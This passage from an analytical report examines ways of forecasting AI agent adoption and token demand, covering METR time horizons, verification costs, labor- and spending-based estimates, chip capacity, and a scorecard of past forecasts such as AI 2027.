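| p = 0.02, q = 0.8 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 11.6 | 21.6 | 57 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| p = 0.002, q = 0.75 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 11.6 | 22.1 | 71 | 205 | 496 | 1,000 |

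After four years the two markets differ by less than 3%, and counts of users are rarely that accurate. Forecasters can estimate the final level from the data only around when yearly additions peak. In the smaller market that happens in year 7, after more than half of its eventual users have joined.

Personal agents are far from that point. Meta's figure of 10 million Muse accounts covered only a month and a half. The curve also assumes that people adopt one at a time, but OpenAI turned on its Dots agents by default for whole companies.

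An adoption curve also leaves out how much each person uses agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports on active users of Codex, its coding agent, among its own staff. Between November 2025 and June 2026, their median Codex output rose 13-fold in the legal department, 27-fold in engineering and 56-fold in research.

A forecaster can set m from outside the model, for example at the number of office workers, and take p and q from earlier products such as smartphones. The forecast's accuracy then depends on whether agents spread the way those products did.

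### From task length to use

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the AI is expected to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. If that rate continued, the present maximum of 27 hours would grow to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

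The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested.

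Long tasks are also hard to time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, uses measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates by METR for the rest.

Lengthening tasks by the same factor doesn't always make them harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models already had a time horizon of about an hour by March 2025, so this easier range can't explain the fast growth since then.

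Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. That conclusion requires an assumption about what people will use agents for, as well as what agents can do. Suppose 40% of a firm's work consists of tasks shorter than an hour, 30% of tasks between one and eight hours, 20% of tasks between eight and 40 hours, and 10% of longer ones. If agents' time horizon grows from one hour to 40, the share of work within it rises from 40% to 90%. A 40-fold increase in the horizon therefore raises potential use only 2.25-fold. If the firm had been giving agents a tenth of the work within the horizon, giving them half would raise use fivefold without a better model.

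Whether handing a task to an agent is worthwhile also depends on how long the result takes to check. For example, an agent might succeed half the time on a task that takes a worker four hours. If checking takes half an hour and the worker redoes the failures, the task takes an average of 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 hours of human time, which saves 1.5 hours. If checking takes two and a half hours, the average is 4.5 hours, and the worker would be faster without the agent.

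Software suits agents partly because tests can check it automatically. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When the models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. From the trend, Naam estimated that the best model on September 1, 2026 should succeed 80% of the time on 26.7-hour tasks. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

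These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in ability. Naam's 26.7 hours is a conversion from a general index of AI capabilities, not a METR measurement. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could finish. If 15% of requests fail because of a missing password or a faulty instruction, an agent that does everything else perfectly succeeds only 85% of the time.

The gap looks smaller at a lower success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Internal data like these are a better starting point for predicting use than the benchmark, because they describe work that people actually give to agents.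 The variation also favors forecasting each kind of work separately.

### How fast organizations will change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organizations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society but stayed under its control.

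Others expect agents to spread faster than those technologies did. Agents run on computers that people already have, whereas electricity needed new wiring and machines. Google's Gemini app has passed a billion users, and Rijo reports that the company will add agents to its search engine next. Better agents could also do some of the work of integrating themselves into a company's systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottleneck that would stop AI from speeding up its own development. If that is right, agents could improve a lot before most firms have adapted to current ones.

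OpenAI's own staff provide some evidence that people who don't write software for a living can change how they work within months. The legal, finance and recruiting departments began using Codex for most of their AI work only around April 2026, later than other departments, but they switched much faster. Codex now accounts for more than 85% of the output tokens of the average lawyer or recruiter there.

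But OpenAI makes the tool and has good reason to use it heavily, and other firms are far behind. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that 9% of weekly users at typical firms use plugins, which connect agents to a company's data and tools, compared with 21% at the leading firms and 95% at OpenAI. Growth inside OpenAI also can't continue at its recent pace, since a 56-fold rise in seven months would be about a thousandfold in a year.

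Both sides could be right, because they are mostly talking about different measures. If 5% of firms each use 100 times as many tokens as each of the other 95%, they account for 84% of all tokens, and the total can grow tenfold while most firms barely change. The case for slow change is therefore strongest for the share of firms and workers that rely on agents, and weakest for tokens.

### Working down from the labor force or spending

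A top-down forecast can start from all the work people do:

tokens per day = workers × share of work that agents do × tokens per working day

About 3.5 billion people work. If agents did 1% of that work, and one person's working day took 10 million tokens, they would need 350 trillion tokens a day, or 4 billion a second. All AI providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second for all purposes in early 2026.

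The answer depends almost entirely on the number of tokens assumed per working day. Forecasters have used both 800,000 and 140 million. The same 1% would need 0.3 billion tokens a second at the lower figure and 57 billion at the higher one. Starting from the labor force avoids counting users, but the forecaster still has to know how many tokens a piece of work takes.

The method is more useful for testing a trend. If agents did 1% of the world's work and their token use grew tenfold a year, two years later they would be using enough tokens to do all of it. Long before then, growth would have to slow, each piece of work would have to take more tokens, or agents would have to do things that nobody is paid to do now. The last two are plausible, since a company can have one agent check another or leave an agent watching prices all night.

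A forecast can also start from spending, because companies set budgets in advance. Suppose they spend $500 billion on agents in 2028. At $0.51 per million tokens, the price of typical agent traffic on Claude Sonnet 5 with caching, that buys 31 billion tokens a second. At OpenRouter's average of $0.12, it buys 132 billion. A forecaster who knew the budget exactly could still misestimate token use by a factor of four, even if prices stayed at today's levels.

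That budget can exceed the worker's wages. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, or nearly $6 million over 250 working days. Few employers would pay that for most jobs, but a forecast that capped spending at the cost of the worker would underestimate how much the heaviest users use.

### When demand grows faster than supply

If demand for tokens kept growing tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, after two years demand would be up 100-fold and capacity 11.6-fold, so the ratio of demand to capacity would be 8.7 times what it is now. Either one of these growth rates must change, or prices, model sizes and efficiency must change.

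When chips would run short depends heavily on how fast demand grows. Epoch AI's estimate of capacity for long agent tasks on an open model like Kimi K2.6 is 65 billion tokens a second, counting input and output, which is 13 times the traffic of early 2026. If the ratio of demand to capacity grows 2.9-fold a year, the spare capacity lasts about 2.4 years. At the same rate, it lasts 1.2 years with GPT-5.5, which may cost 3.75 times as much to run. But if tokens grow 3.8-fold a year, as Google's API traffic recently did, the spare capacity on the open model lasts 21 years.

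Epoch AI thinks a shortage is likely soon if the trends continue, especially for agents. But it based that view partly on its estimate for software engineers, which is far above what they use now.

Part of the gap may also arise because token counts include cached tokens, which need little computing. On OpenRouter, the share of agents' tokens that was new to the model fell from about 40% in January 2026 to a little over 10% in September, as caching spread. If total tokens grow tenfold while the new share falls that much, new tokens grow less than threefold, which is slower than capacity. These data come from one service, and chips still need memory to store and read cached text. Another fall of the same proportion would also be hard to achieve, because about 97% of tokens would have to be cached.

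If demand outruns supply, Epoch AI expects the price of the best models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. If half of all tokens move to a model that costs a tenth as much to run, the same chips can process 1.8 times as many tokens. Raising the share of chips used for inference from 44% to 66% would add another factor of 1.5. To close the rest of the 8.7-fold gap, better software and caching would have to cut the computing needed per token by a factor of 3.2 in two years. Cheaper tokens could also increase demand (the rebound effect).

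A combined model would estimate demand for each kind of use at today's prices, estimate capacity separately, and raise the price until the two match. Suppose coding agents, office agents and free chatbots would each use 100 units of capacity at today's prices, but the chips can supply only 120. Doubling the price cuts coding use by 25%, office use by 65% and chatbot use by 90%:

75 + 35 + 10 = 120

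Chip supply sets the total here, but the forecaster needs the bottom-up detail to see how that total is divided among uses. Cutting every use by the same proportion would give coding agents 40 units instead of 75. When chips are plentiful, capacity no longer limits deployment, and the forecast depends on the demand estimate. The weakest input is how strongly customers respond to price, because most agent products are too new to have produced much evidence on it.

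### Forecasts that have come due

Few forecasts about agents are old enough to score, and most of those are about what agents can do rather than how much they are used. *AI 2027* describes personal agents struggling to win wide use in mid-2025 while coding agents begin to change programmers' work. Later events fit that description. Meta and OpenAI launched their mass-market personal agents only in the second half of 2026, and software made up nearly half of the agent tool calls that Anthropic studied in early 2026. The scenario also describes cheaper agents unsettling the job market for junior programmers in late 2026. Neither passage gives a number of users, so both are hard to prove wrong.

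The scenario's revenue forecast is easier to test. Dean started from OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, and assumed that growth would slow gradually. This gave the leading company $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, with revenue running at $50 billion a year by the end of 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, supported the projection by looking at how fast the fastest-growing companies had gone from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue, and by estimating demand and prices for different kinds of agent.

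The forecast for the end of 2026 now looks too low. Li and Bye project $1 trillion by the end of 2027, with fivefold growth a year, which implies about $200 billion a year for the leading AI companies now. Even if three companies split that equally, each would have about $67 billion.

How well *AI 2027* has forecast AI ability depends on the measure. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, compared the scenario with results on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. *AI 2027* forecast that the best score, about 64% when the scenario came out, would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. The actual best score that month was 75%, roughly half of the expected gain. By November 2026, METR estimated that AI had about doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz puts several months ahead of the scenario. Yet by Naam's comparison, the scenario's forecast of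 task length was more than 100 times what OpenAI and Google saw in their own work.

Causal arguments have done poorly at predicting task length. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reviewed reasons to think that much larger training runs could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, as companies ran out of room to expand one kind of training. Growth was still tenfold a year in November, but it could still slow in 2027.

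The accuracy of simple extrapolation depended on which trend the forecaster chose, as it did for solar power. In METR's data from 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled every seven months. Starting from about one hour in March 2025, that rate would have given 7 hours by November 2026, a quarter of the 27 hours METR found on a newer set of tasks. The pace of 2025 alone, which Greenblatt put at one doubling every 135 days, would have given about 23 hours.

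Company targets are harder to score because the company usually judges whether it has met them. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met this goal, and defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate.

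| Forecast | Method | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company's revenue, yearly rate at end of 2026 | Slowing trend | $50 billion | Probably at least $67 billion |
| Agents' tokens per day worldwide in 2029 (IDC) | Bottom-up count | 3.7 trillion | About 28 trillion on OpenRouter alone in 2026 |
| Best SWE-bench score, August 2025 | Scenario | 85% | 75% |
| Task length, August 2025 | Argument about training | 8 hours | 2.3 hours |
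| Task length, November 2026 | Seven-month doubling | 7 hours | Up to 27 hours |
| Growth in task length, 2026–2027 | Argument about training | Slower than tenfold a year | Tenfold so far |
| Automated research intern, September 2026 | Company target | Achieved | Achieved, by OpenAI's own measure |

Only the revenue and token forecasts concern how much people use AI, and the revenue figure includes chatbots. Both forecasts were too low, although one extended a trend and the other added up counts of the parts. Two cases can't show which method is better, especially when the same surge in demand caused both errors.
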